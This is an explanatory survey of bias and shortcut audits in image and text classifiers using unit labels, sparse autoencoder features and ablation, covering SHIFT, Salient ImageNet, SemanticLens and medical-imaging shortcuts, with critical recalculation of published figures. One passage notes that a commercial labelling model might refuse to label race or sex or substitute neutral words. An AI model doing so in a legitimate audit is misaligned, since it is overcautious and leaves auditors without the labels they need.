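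Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, reduce the agent's work by selecting features before it tests them. They start with a trained classifier and a sparse autoencoder with thousands of features, and build a small second classifier that imitates the first. In each round, they find the inputs on which the two classifiers disagree most and add the feature that best accounts for the disagreement. The second classifier typically needs only a few dozen features. They judge that testing every feature in the dictionary with an agent would be impractical, but that an agent could test a few dozen and a person could check them. They want a person to check because a feature with an accurate name may still be a shortcut.

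In a bias audit, this kind of selection can miss a feature that the original classifier relies on. If 97% of the bulldogs are in jungle, a "jungle" feature adds little once the procedure has a "bulldog" feature, so it may never select "jungle", even if the original classifier uses it. Stammer and colleagues partly guard against this by looking for new features in the regions of a picture that the original classifier uses and the small one doesn't. An auditor can also include some bulldogs on beaches among the pictures used for the selection, so that the two features no longer predict the same thing.

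## Audits for race, gender and other personal attributes

A classifier trained for ordinary use has no deliberately planted bias to check an audit against. A unit that responds to women's faces is also only weak evidence that the classifier treats women worse.

### Face units in networks trained on blurred faces

MILAN's developers carried out an early audit for personal attributes in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. Many ImageNet photographs contain people, even where the class is an object. To protect their privacy, other researchers had blurred the faces in these photographs and released classifiers trained on the result. The audit examined whether such classifiers still learn to detect faces. It had four steps:

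1. Take 12 classifiers trained on the blurred pictures, and their counterparts trained on the ordinary ones.
2. Use MILAN to label the same subset of convolutional units in both.
3. Pick out the units whose labels contain "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth".
4. Inspect the exemplars of these units by hand. All the exemplars came from unblurred pictures.

The researchers found 213 units selective for human faces in the ordinary classifiers and 142 in the blurred ones, a drop of a third. Some of the 142 appeared to respond more to particular groups. The paper shows two examples from one blurred classifier, where one unit responded more to female faces and another responded more to Asian faces.

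The paper doesn't explain how a network learns to detect faces from pictures in which they are blurred. The network may have learned partly from animal faces, because ImageNet contains many dogs and other animals. The blurring may also have missed some people's faces.

The audit gives good evidence that face units exist in the blurred classifiers, because people checked the exemplars. It is weaker evidence of how many there are. Nobody would have inspected a unit labelled "people", "hair" or "woman", because those labels contain none of the five search words. If the labels miss more face units in one set of classifiers than in the other, the comparison between their counts is also unreliable. Suppose both sets had 300 face units, and the search words caught 71% of them in the ordinary classifiers and about 47% in the blurred ones. The counts would be 213 and 142, even though blurring had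 removed no face units.

The evidence on sex and ethnicity is weaker still. The paper's abstract describes the units as sensitive to race and gender, but the caption under the two examples says only that they "appear to preferentially (but not exclusively) respond" to certain groups. A skewed set of exemplars can arise by chance. If half the faces in the probe set were women's and no unit distinguished the sexes, each unit would have a 1.8% chance of showing at least 12 women among its 15 exemplars, so two or three of the 142 units would appear to be "female face" units. To rule this out, an auditor could use new pictures of people whose sex is recorded and calculate how often a woman's face activates the unit more than a man's.

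The researchers wanted to know whether blurring reduces a model's reliance on images of people, but they did not measure that reliance. They could have switched off the face units, as they did with text units in another experiment in the same paper. Without that test, nobody knows whether any class score depends on the face units. The audit also didn't compare results for different groups of people, so it can't show whether anyone is treated worse.

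### Encoding an attribute and discriminating by it

A network encodes an attribute if someone could work it out from the network's activations. It discriminates by the attribute if changing the attribute changes its output. Brown and colleagues' skin-condition classifier encoded age, but this encoding did not clearly explain the classifier's unequal errors.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of hospital staff into doctors and nurses. In its last layer, a unit labelled "female face" activates at 2 for women and 0 for men, so the network encodes sex perfectly. If the unit has the same weight for both classes, it raises both scores equally and never changes the classification. If its weight is 0.5 for "nurse" and 0 for "doctor", it raises a woman's nurse score by 1. That would lower a 62% probability of "doctor" to 38%.

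A unit with unequal weights may not disadvantage any group overall. If a unit for short hair raises the "doctor" score mostly for men, the "female face" unit might raise it for women and cancel the effect. Removing the "female face" unit would then create a gap in error rates. The auditor therefore has to compare each group's error rates before and after ablating the unit.

The table below gives invented results for 500 pictures per group. The auditor fixes the unit's activation at 1, its average over men and women, so that the unit no longer distinguishes them.

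| Group | Errors with the unit active | Errors with the unit fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Women doctors | 24% | 12% |
| Men doctors | 8% | 10% |
| Women nurses | 6% | 9% |
| Men nurses | 22% | 11% |

Among doctors, the gap in error rates between women and men falls from 16 percentage points to 2. Among nurses, where men had more errors, it also falls from 16 to 2. The classifier had been using the unit as evidence for "nurse", which caused most of the inequality. Some inequality may remain, because with 500 pictures per group the margin of error on a 2-point gap is about 4 points.

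Another classifier might have the same error rates for doctors and a unit with the same label, but respond differently to the ablation:

| Group | Errors with the unit active | Errors with the unit fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Women doctors | 24% | 24% |
| Men doctors | 8% | 8% |
| Women nurses | 20% | 21% |
| Men nurses | 7% | 7% |

Here the gap among doctors stays at 16 points, so deleting the unit would not help. The error rates for nurses suggest this is because the classifier is worse at recognising women in both jobs, whereas the other one mistook women for nurses and men for doctors. Its training pictures of women may have been fewer or poorer, and if so, it needs more or better ones.

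If the errors follow the stereotype and still don't change when the auditor fixes the unit's value, other units probably carry the same information. The auditor can then fix the units for long hair, earrings and make-up as well. The auditor should also report the error rates, not only the gap between them. If fixing a unit left the error rate for women doctors at 24% and raised the rate for men doctors to 22%, the gap would almost vanish, but women doctors would be misclassified as often as before.

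### Inputs that differ only in the attribute

A difference in error rates between groups doesn't prove that the attribute caused it, because photographs of men and women usually differ in other ways too. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) measures these other differences in four collections of photographs used to test for gender bias. The study trained classifiers to predict a person's gender from one other feature at a time, such as the objects in the picture, its colours or its background. All three features predicted gender well above the 50% expected from guessing, and objects predicted it best. Lighting predicted gender at close to chance in three of the collections, COCO-gender, FACET and MIAP.

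A model that responds only to objects could therefore appear to respond to gender in these collections. The auditor can separate the effect of gender from that of objects by using matched inputs. For the hospital classifier, an image editor could change a man into a woman and leave the uniform, room and pose unchanged. Suppose that in 200 such pairs, the answer changes from "doctor" to "nurse" 30 times and from "nurse" to "doctor" 6 times. The net effect is 24 of 200 pairs, or 12%. Someone has to inspect the pairs, because the editor may also swap a white coat for scrubs.

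Matched inputs are easier to make with text, because the auditor can change the names, pronouns and words such as "husband" in a biography and leave the rest unchanged.

Matched inputs test whether a classifier's output depends on sex, while ablation tests whether a particular unit contributes to that dependence. If the matched pairs show an effect and ablating the "female face" unit doesn't reduce it, the classifier is using something other than that unit to discriminate by sex. If the pairs show no effect but error rates still differ, the cause is probably some other difference between the groups.

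### Removing gender from a biography classifier

Text classifiers have provided a more complete test than the blurred-face audit. Bias in Bios is a collection of professional biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. A classifier trained on it should predict profession, and gender is a spurious cue. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used it to plant an extreme bias. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in these biographies, so the classifier could fit the training data equally well by detecting either one.

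They then tried to remove the bias without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses. Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Train sparse autoencoders on the activations at several places in every layer of the language model.
2. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy, and keep those with a large effect. This left 67 features.
3. Have a person read the passages that activate each feature most, and the words it makes more or less likely, and decide whether the feature is relevant to the task.
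4. Set the irrelevant features to zero. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features for words associated with women.
5. If accuracy has suffered, train the classifier further on the original biased data.

A feature's estimated effect was the average gradient at ten points between its activation and zero, multiplied by the change in activation. The average is less likely than a single gradient to miss a feature that matters.

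The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The "gender" column shows how often the classifier answered "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50% in that column.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
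| After SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed instead | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The profession and gender figures together reveal how uneven the original classifier was. Let m be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and n its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. A correct answer also matches the person's gender in the m groups, and an incorrect one does in the n groups, so

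profession = (m + n) / 2 and gender = (m + 1 − n) / 2

This gives an average accuracy of 99.3% on the groups that fit the stereotype (m) and 24.5% on the groups that go against it (n). After SHIFT, m is 92.5% and n is 84.5%. The worst group is at 76.0%, so the other group that goes against the stereotype must be at about 93%. SHIFT therefore removed most of the bias, but the classifier was still much less accurate on one group than on the rest until the further training.

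SHIFT fills the main gaps in the blurred-face audit by removing the suspected features and measuring the effect on each group. Choosing the features by human judgement also worked about as well as choosing them with gender labels. When Marks and colleagues instead removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, accuracy was again 88.5% for profession, with 54.3% for gender.

The method doesn't require the auditor to know the spurious cue in advance, but the researchers knew it because they had planted it. Someone who hadn't been thinking about gender might have judged some of the 55 features differently. The language model was also very small, and few real biases are as strong as the planted one.

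SHIFT depended on the sparse autoencoders. The researchers tried to judge ordinary neurons in the same way, but almost none had a clear meaning, so they gave up. Even when they used gender labels to choose which 55 neurons to remove, accuracy in the worst group reached only 41.5%. An auditor who labelled this model's neurons directly would probably have found few useful labels.

### Biases that the autoencoder misses

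An auditor can't remove a gender feature that the autoencoder never learned. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested this by keeping only the first 4,096 of the 32,768 features in each autoencoder. Accuracy in the worst group after the procedure was then 48.6%, compared with 76.0% for the full set, and further training raised it only to 57.1%.

They also retrieved text similar to the biographies from a large general collection, using five biographies as examples, and trained the cut-down autoencoders further on it. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 78.8%. An auditor should therefore train the autoencoder on the kind of text or pictures the classifier handles, especially if the suspected attribute is rare in general data.

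The study's main result is less secure. With the same further training, the full-sized autoencoders reportedly reached 88.5% accuracy in the worst group, up 12.5 points from 76.0% for the comparison. But if the groups are equal in size, the reported profession accuracy of 90.2% and gender figure of 53.4% imply an average of 86.8% for female professors and male nurses. The worst group can't be above that average, so the 88.5% conflicts with the other two figures. The 76.0% is also identical to Marks and colleagues' result from human judgements, whereas Muhamed and colleagues used recorded gender to help choose features, so some of the gain may come from how the features were chosen.

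### Automating the judgement

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ranked the features as in the husky example, multiplying each feature's weight in the class score by the difference between its average activations for the two classes. For each top feature, they gave Claude five passages that strongly activated the feature and five words the feature made more likely. Claude then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature related to gender and to profession.

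Their main purpose was to compare autoencoders, so they turned the result into a score:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data − accuracy before)

By this formula, Marks and colleagues' original experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, or 1.00 with further training. The formula uses average accuracy, so *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) goes too far in describing a score of 1.0 as the perfect removal of all spurious bias. The classifier that scores 1.00 was still 2.9 points less accurate in its worst group than the one trained on balanced data.

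Later automated scores are much lower. Gadgil and colleagues removed the top 20 gender features from Pythia-70M for four pairs of professions and obtained scores between 0.003 and 0.066, depending on the pair and the type of autoencoder. The difference may be partly because Marks and colleagues removed nearly three times as many features, and from every layer instead of one. Redundant features may also have contributed. The score fell when Gadgil and colleagues combined several autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They suggest that the combination contained more than 20 similar gender features, so removing 20 left others that preserved the bias.

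Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, obtained a score of 0.174 by removing 10 features from a larger model, Gemma-2-2b, and 0.351 by removing 500. Scores varied with the random seed, so a difference between two single runs with 500 features was meaningful only if it was at least 0.086. With 500 features, the score also fell as the autoencoder trained, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use the score to evaluate autoencoders.

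This criticism applies to ranking autoencoders, not to repairing a classifier with SHIFT. If removing certain features raises accuracy for female professors from 24% to 76%, the classifier has improved, regardless of the autoencoder's score. An auditor should measure that change directly rather than choose an autoencoder by its published score.

These later experiments also provide little evidence about labels, because Gadgil and colleagues chose the features using recorded gender, without a judge. Karvonen and colleagues had offered this as a faster option, partly because scores with and without Claude's judgements were strongly correlated (0.81). This method works as a benchmark, but it can't reveal a bias that nobody has recorded.

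### Neurons for stereotypes

In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (January 2026), Voria, Openja and colleagues looked for individual neurons that store stereotypes in four versions of BERT. They took 1,018 stereotypes from an existing collection, covering nine categories such as age, disability, race and religion. For each stereotype, GPT-4o mini wrote ten sentences expressing it with the group left blank. For example, BERT might have to fill in "young people" as the group accused of lacking a work ethic.

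The researchers then used gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to filling in the group. They found an average of 1.3 to 2.5 neurons per stereotype, with little overlap between stereotypes. Setting these neurons to zero raised the model's perplexity on the sentences, which means it gave the missing group a lower probability.

They describe the effect as selective, but their figures show considerable side effects. In one version of BERT, the ratio they use to measure the increase was 2.34 for the targeted stereotypes and 2.03 for the control sentences. In another, the ratios were 1.71 and 1.31. The control sentences expressed stereotypes from the other categories, so the comparison can't show how much worse the model became at handling ordinary language. Removing the same number of random neurons would help separate the loss of a stereotype from general damage.

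The study also tested classifiers built on BERT, such as ones that detect rudeness or sentiment in software developers' messages. Switching off the stereotype neurons after the model was trained for the task did not change average accuracy on rudeness, tone and sentiment. The researchers take this as evidence that removing the neurons is safe. It also suggests that the finished classifiers hardly used those neurons, so removing them may not make the classifiers any fairer.

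Average accuracy can hide changes in how the classifier treats messages about one group, because a few answers could go from right to wrong while a few others go from wrong to right. The study reports no error rates by group. An auditor could look for such changes by swapping the group names in messages and checking whether the classifier's answer changes, both before and after switching off the neurons.

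The researchers started from a list of known stereotypes and searched for the neurons behind them, instead of labelling every neuron and looking for something suspicious. The neurons therefore have no labels in the usual sense, and the method can only find stereotypes already on the list.

### When the labelling model is biased

Auditors who rely on labels also depend on the labelling model to mention race, sex or age. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge in the automated version of SHIFT, often gave a rating of 0 to features that were related to the concept, so Karvonen and colleagues counted any rating of 1 or more as related. They compared its ratings with their own on 60 examples, using a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. For yes-or-no judgements split evenly, that would mean agreeing on 72% and 79% of features. They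 had adjusted the judge's instructions using these same examples, so agreement on new features may be lower.

A labelling model shown pictures of people may describe what they are doing and leave out attributes such as gender, as happened at first with Bouanani and colleagues' unit for women. Contrasting pictures solved the problem in that case, so a labelling model can name such attributes when the pictures make the difference clear.

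A labeling model may also mention an attribute for some groups only. If it writes "woman" for pictures of women but "person" for pictures of men, the auditor will find units for women and overlook units for men. The labels would then misrepresent what the network has learned. MILAN could learn to do the same from the human-written descriptions it was trained on. Its developers acknowledge that these descriptions may be noisy, and that the model may behave unexpectedly on unfamiliar pictures.

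A commercial model might also refuse to label a person's race or sex, or use a neutral word instead. This would harm an audit more than random errors would, because the missing labels would be the ones the auditor most needs. Neutral words are harder to notice than refusals, which are easy to count, because "people in an office" looks like a good label.

The auditor can measure this problem before starting by testing the labelling model on synthetic units that respond to a person's sex or age, as some of Li and colleagues' detectors did. Suppose the model names the sex for 18 of 20 units that respond to women but only 5 of 20 that respond to men. A shortage of "man" labels in the real network would then be weak evidence that few of its units respond to men.

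When the auditor already knows which attributes to check, it is safer not to rely on free-text labels. Given pictures with recorded sex, race and age, the auditor can calculate the AUC of every unit for each attribute, as INVERT does, and test the units with the highest and lowest values. Without such records, the auditor can add words such as "woman", "man" and the names of ethnic groups to CLIP-Dissect's list. This prevents refusals, because CLIP only scores the words it is given. CLIP may still score them in a biased way, so the auditor has to confirm the results on pictures that people have checked.

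## Audits for shortcuts in object and medical image classifiers

An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, and nobody can list in advance every misleading cue for each one. An auditor can instead start with the units that contribute most to a class score and sort them by whether they respond to the object or to something else. In the first large audits of this kind, people did the sorting. Later audits compare the units with written lists of acceptable and unacceptable concepts.

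### Five units per class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a feature "core" if it is always part of the object, and spurious otherwise. They took their units from the last layer before the class scores of a ResNet50 that had gone through adversarial training, which means practising on pictures with tiny changes that cause mistakes. People tend to find the units of such networks easier to interpret. The audit had three steps:

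1. For each class, keep the five units that contribute most to its score, on average, over the pictures that the network assigns to it.
2. Show crowd workers the five pictures from the class that activate the unit most, with heatmaps, and versions of the pictures that a program has altered to activate the unit even more.
3. Ask five workers whether the unit focuses on the main object, a separate object or the background, and go with the majority.

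The study covered five units for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 class-unit pairs. The workers judged 160 of these pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious. Spurious units were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so checking lower-ranked units would probably reveal more.

Singla and Feizi then used the units as detectors to test an ordinary ResNet50. For each unit, they took the 65 training pictures of the class that activated it most, added noise to the region where it was active, and measured how far the ResNet50's accuracy fell. For the class "drake", a male duck, accuracy started at 95.4%. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, cut it by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to a core region, such as the bird's head, cut it by at most 4.6 points. This is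 good evidence that the network recognises drakes largely by their surroundings, which its accuracy on the standard pictures does not reveal.

In 34 of the 93 classes, some spurious region mattered at least 20 points more than some core region. This criterion is generous because a class needs only one such pair to count and may have four core units to compare. Noise is also an imperfect test, because the network may never have seen a noisy patch of water.

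### Ranking pictures by a spurious unit

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up co-authored by Singla and Feizi, replaced the noise with natural pictures. It first extended the sorting to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. People judged 630 of 5,000 class-unit pairs to be spurious, and these pairs covered 357 classes. Whether a unit is spurious depends on the class. Unit 595, for example, responds to flowers, so it is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly".

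The next step was to rank the pictures within each class by how strongly they activate its spurious units:

spuriosity = average over the class's spurious units of (activation − class mean) / class standard deviation

If an otter picture activates a "water" unit at 7, and otter pictures average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, that unit contributes 1.5 to the picture's ranking score. Otters in rippling water rank highest and otters on land lowest. The spurious gap is the classifier's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked test pictures of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest. This lets an auditor measure the effect of a missing background without collecting or editing any pictures.

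All 89 models that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the low-ranked pictures, by 10 to 30 points on average across the classes. Models tended to have large gaps for the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. The researchers take this as a sign that bias depends more on the training data than on the type of network. That is plausible, but some of the correlation must come from testing every model on the same 20 pictures per class, since every model may miss a low-ranked otter that is half hidden behind a log.

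An auditor who wants a result for a single class should use more than ten pictures at each end. With only ten, if a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on both kinds of picture, the measured gap has a standard error of 18 points. A gap of 20 points for "otter" would therefore mean little by itself, although an average over 357 classes is reliable.

In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative, meaning the models did better without the spurious feature. The most striking case was "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the high-ranked pictures. Those pictures show most of a car, and ImageNet also has classes for cars. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-ranked pictures contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones. A negative gap may therefore indicate a problem with the test labels, and if an auditor reports only the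 average over all classes, the negative gaps will cancel out some of the positive ones.

The ranking can also help repair a model. Wang and colleagues refitted the final layer of five models on the 100 lowest-ranked training pictures of each affected class, and stopped once the gap fell below 5 points. This lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Refitting on 100 random pictures per class did not close the gap.

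### A racial cue in a hair-colour classifier

Adversarial training is slow and needs a lot of data. Wang and colleagues found that they could skip it for a new task by keeping the units of their ImageNet network and fitting only a new final layer. They tried this with a classifier that separates blond from brown hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which most people with blond hair are women.

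Some of the most important units focused on faces and skin instead of hair. For these units, the people in the top-ranked pictures appeared to be of a different race from those in the bottom-ranked pictures. The researchers concluded that a classifier may associate brown skin with brown hair and so fail on blond people with brown skin. They believe nobody had reported this bias in CelebA before, although researchers had used the dataset for years to study bias related to sex.

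The suspicion is well founded but unconfirmed, because it rests on exemplars and heatmaps, and the researchers did not report error rates by race. To confirm it, an auditor could compare errors on blond people with brown skin and blond people with pale skin, or edit the skin colour in the images without changing the hair. Singla and Feizi had warned that their method might miss race and gender because heatmaps can't highlight them. The method worked here because skin is a region that a heatmap can highlight. Crowd workers would find it harder to recognise a unit that responded to sex through the overall shape of a face.

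### Searching the units by text

Sorting 5,000 pairs by hand is feasible once, but a developer who retrains a classifier every month can't repeat it each time. SemanticLens, the 2025 system of Dreyer and colleagues, automates the comparison. It represents each unit as a point in the embedding space of an image-text model such as CLIP:

1. Take the 30 or so pictures that activate the unit most, and crop each to the part that caused the activation.
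2. Compute the embedding of every crop and average them.
3. Compute the embedding of a word or phrase, and measure its similarity to the unit's average. Subtract the similarity of an empty text, which serves as a baseline.

An auditor can then search the units with text queries. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the query "person" returned one unit for hijabs and another for dark skin, and "watermark" returned units for text laid over pictures. Earlier researchers had mostly found watermark units by chance.

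For an audit, someone writes one list of valid concepts for a class and another of spurious ones. Each unit gets two scores:

valid score = highest similarity to any valid concept − similarity to the empty text

spurious score = highest similarity to any spurious concept − similarity to the empty text

A unit that matters to the class should have a positive valid score and a negative spurious one. A positive spurious score is a warning. If neither score is positive, the unit is unexpected, and a person should look at its exemplars. Each score uses the best match in its list, so it depends on the list's length. With fifty valid concepts for "ox", nearly any unit for an animal will resemble one of them more than it resembles an empty text.

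### What the "ox" score depends on

Dreyer and colleagues audited the class "ox". Their list of valid concepts included curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body. Some important units matched none of the concepts on their list, so they looked at the exemplars and found an Indian person, palm trees and a watermark. All three appear with oxen in ImageNet, where many pictures show farmers ploughing. They added these concepts to the spurious list and repeated the comparison. This time, the units that contributed to "ox" included some that matched rough fur and curved horns, but also some that matched palm trees, Indian people and carts.

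The unexpected units were the most useful part of this audit. Nobody auditing an ox classifier would have thought to test for palm trees. The unit for Indian people also contributed to the classes "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw", so the finding about oxen led to three more classes to check.

To test whether the spurious concepts affect the classifier's "ox" score, the researchers generated pictures of these concepts without an ox and compared their scores with those of real ox pictures. When the generated pictures showed only a person, a palm tree or a cart, the AUC was above 0.98, meaning that real ox pictures almost always scored higher. When they showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and the classifier ranked "ox" in its top five of 1,000 classes for over half of them.

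The result for the combined pictures is fairly strong evidence that the surroundings raise the score, since a class picked at random would be in the top five only 0.5% of the time. An auditor should still check that the image generator hasn't drawn an ox in front of the cart. The auditor would also have to switch off the flagged units to learn how much of the effect passes through them.

Dreyer and colleagues repeated the comparison with valid concepts for 26 more ImageNet classes. Every class had at least one important unit that matched no valid concept. These included units for snow in the class "shovel", a child in "screwdriver" and a Black person in "steel drum".

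The finding that none of 26 classes passed may overstate the problem. A class fails if even one of its important units is for a background, and a small contribution from snow in recognising a shovel may never change the classifier's answer. The "steel drum" case deserves more attention because it involves a sensitive attribute. If the classifier recognises the instrument less often when a white musician plays it, or reports one when a Black musician plays something else, users would encounter those errors. Pairs of pictures that differ only in the musician could show whether either happens.

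Comparing classifiers by their share of valid units is also risky. In VGG-16, an older network, many units matched neither list, partly because they were polysemantic. Networks with more units per layer had higher valid scores, which may mean they rely less on backgrounds, or only that their units are easier to name.

### Labels for classes with a known answer

*Salient ImageNet* provides a set of units in a real classifier that people have already sorted, which is rare. In 2026 Zaigrajew and colleagues used it to compare LINE with DEXTER, a 2025 method by Carnemolla and colleagues that adjusts an image generator's text prompt until the resulting pictures activate a unit strongly. DEXTER needs gradients from the classifier, while LINE needs only activations.

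The comparison covered five units for each of six classes, three that depend mainly on core features and three with heavy bias. The table gives the labels for all 30 units.

| Class | DEXTER's labels | LINE's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep (core) | tractor, truck, tractor, truck, ford | golfcart, European fire salamander, tractor, pickup, limousine |
| Daisy (core) | flower, daisy, daisy, daisy, daisy | sulphur-crested cockatoo, ground beetle, spiny, daisy, tick spider |
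| Rifle (core) | pistol, gun, rifle, gun, pistol | revolver, tripod, grand piano, gun accessory, revolver |
| Patio (biased) | porch, chair, window, residence, room | sliding door, oxcart, iPod, golfcart, barber chair |
| Bathing cap (biased) | child, shoulder, look, baby, population | head, swimsuit, macaque, shower cap, graduation attire |
| Seat belt (biased) | leg, face, field, railway, park | scooter mower, eye coverings, car mirror, car mirror, car mirror |

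The labels only partly support Zaigrajew and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods agree closely on the classes without bias. All 15 of DEXTER's labels for those classes name the object or a close relative, such as a truck for a jeep, but only about eight of LINE's do. An auditor who read LINE's labels for "daisy" would look for a dependence on cockatoos and beetles. Some of these units may respond to insects on flowers, and the crowd workers may have missed it, but the simpler explanation is that LINE mislabeled them.

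LINE did better than DEXTER on some of the biased classes. For example, "car mirror" is a more useful clue about a seat-belt classifier than "field" or "railway". On average, LINE's pictures also activated the units more strongly than DEXTER's. Nobody scored the labels for accuracy, and six classes are too few to say which method would find more biases. A proper test would give judges only the labels, without the class names, and ask them to guess which classes are biased.

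### Rulers, plasters and pacemakers

Medical images contain many objects that are unrelated to the disease but reveal something about how the patient was treated. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) searched classifiers trained on four public datasets for units that respond to these objects. Some of the shortcuts were already in the data, and the researchers added others so that they would know what the search should find.

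| Dataset | Shortcuts already present | Planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, skin lesions | Plasters near benign lesions; rulers and skin markings near malignant ones | A black circle, as from a microscope, on melanomas |
| HyperKvasir, digestive tract | Insertion tubes, mostly where nothing is abnormal | A timestamp on pictures showing disease |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Pacemakers, more often with enlarged hearts | Extra brightness with enlarged hearts |
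| PTB-XL, electrical recordings of the heart | None named | Static noise in one channel with a thickened left ventricle |

The timestamp imitates the marks that scanners add to their images. These marks can reveal which hospital an image came from. Pahde and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained to detect pneumonia learned to recognise the hospital system, because the disease was more common in some hospitals than in others.

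Their method records how much each unit contributes to the class score on every picture, and places units close together on a map if their contributions rise and fall together. It doesn't use text labels. A person then inspects the units that lie apart from the rest. In a ResNet50 melanoma classifier, these outliers included groups of units for rulers and for a bluish tint. A related method that compares activations also found units for white hair.

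This works well when a few units handle the shortcut. The timestamp and the static noise did not stand out clearly, and the researchers explain that a shortcut may not look like an outlier if it dominates the network. Extra brightness was hard to see on the map of units but easy to find by grouping the pictures. At least one method found each shortcut. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would need to run every method, and could still overlook a group that doesn't look suspicious.

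Dreyer and colleagues used text queries to search for similar shortcuts. They audited a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions, also trained on ISIC 2019. They took their valid concepts from the ABCDE rule, a dermatologists' checklist of asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. The network had units for valid signs, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion, but it also had one each for measurement scales, blue plasters and red skin. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and scales slightly towards melanoma.

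Correctly labelling a network's units may do little to help remove a learned bias. The researchers deleted 40 of the 512 units in the last hidden layer, all with labels for spurious concepts. As an alternative, they retrained the network after removing the affected pictures and pasting artefacts at random onto others. Both versions did slightly better on pictures without artefacts. But when the researchers gave the pictures a reddish tint, the network with deleted units still lost over 20 points of accuracy on lesions that were not melanoma, while the retrained network was much less sensitive to the tint.

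The direction of that error is odd, because if the network treats red skin as evidence against melanoma, a red tint should make it more likely to get harmless lesions right. Perhaps a tint over the whole picture affects the network differently from inflamed skin around a lesion. The label "red skin" did not predict the effect of changing the colour, so an auditor should test the colour itself.

Deleting units may also fail because a shortcut is spread over many of them. Pahde and colleagues found that directions were generally better than even the best single unit for each artefact at ranking pictures with that artefact above those without. Removing a direction didn't fully fix the problem either. After a repair that removed the direction only from pictures with the artefact, the skin classifier's accuracy was 87% without the black circle and 60% with it. For the timestamp, the figures were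 97% and 92%.

### General and specialist labelling models

A general-purpose labelling model can recognise everyday objects such as rulers and plasters. It has more trouble with medical signs, as Bouanani and colleagues found when they applied Contrastive Semantic Projection to skin lesions. A label such as "brown spot" would fit almost every unit in a melanoma classifier, so an auditor couldn't use it to separate the valid units from the rest. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect the same problem with LINE, because its language model may lack the medical concepts.

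Specialist image-text models help match phrases to pictures. Dreyer and colleagues used WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions, so that a phrase such as "blue-white veil" would match the right pictures. Bouanani and colleagues used the same model and had GPT-5.2 write the candidate labels. They tested 64 sparse autoencoder features on ISIC 2019, which has about 25,000 pictures. No image generator was available for skin lesions, so they could check the labels only by correlation, using a third model, DermLIP, to score how well each picture fitted the label.

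| Labelling method | Basic list only | With labels from exemplars | With labels from exemplars and contrasting pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| SemanticLens | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection (γ = 0.5) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The basic list included the eight diagnoses in the dataset. Better candidate labels raised the correlation for Contrastive Semantic Projection from 0.17 to 0.25. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect is small, given a standard error of about 0.02 on each figure. One feature's label changed from "hair shafts present" to "dense scalp hairs" when the labelling model also received contrasting pictures. The more specific label is more useful for an audit because it suggests that the feature may indicate where on the body the lesion is. The researchers' examples include no feature for rulers or plasters, so they don't show whether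 the method would find these.

A specialist model can also share the biases of the classifier it helps to audit. If it learned from the same kind of archive, in which rulers lie beside malignant lesions, its embedding for a ruler may be close to the one for "melanoma". A unit that detects rulers could then get a plausible medical label. The risk was greatest in the study by Bouanani and colleagues, because WhyLesionCLIP was both the model under audit and the model that matched the labels. Using DermLIP for the check was sensible, but it helps only if DermLIP learned from different images. An auditor can test for shared bias by giving the labelling model images of a ruler on healthy skin and checking whether it scores "ruler" or "melanoma" higher.

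### Who decides that a feature is spurious

In *Salient ImageNet*, a majority of five crowd workers decided whether a feature was spurious, and anything outside the object counted as spurious. That rule suits object classes such as drakes and seat belts. With SemanticLens, whoever writes the lists of valid and spurious concepts decides. Pahde and colleagues leave the judgement to people, ideally a group of developers and medical experts, because an unusual unit may reflect a valid sign that the network rarely uses.

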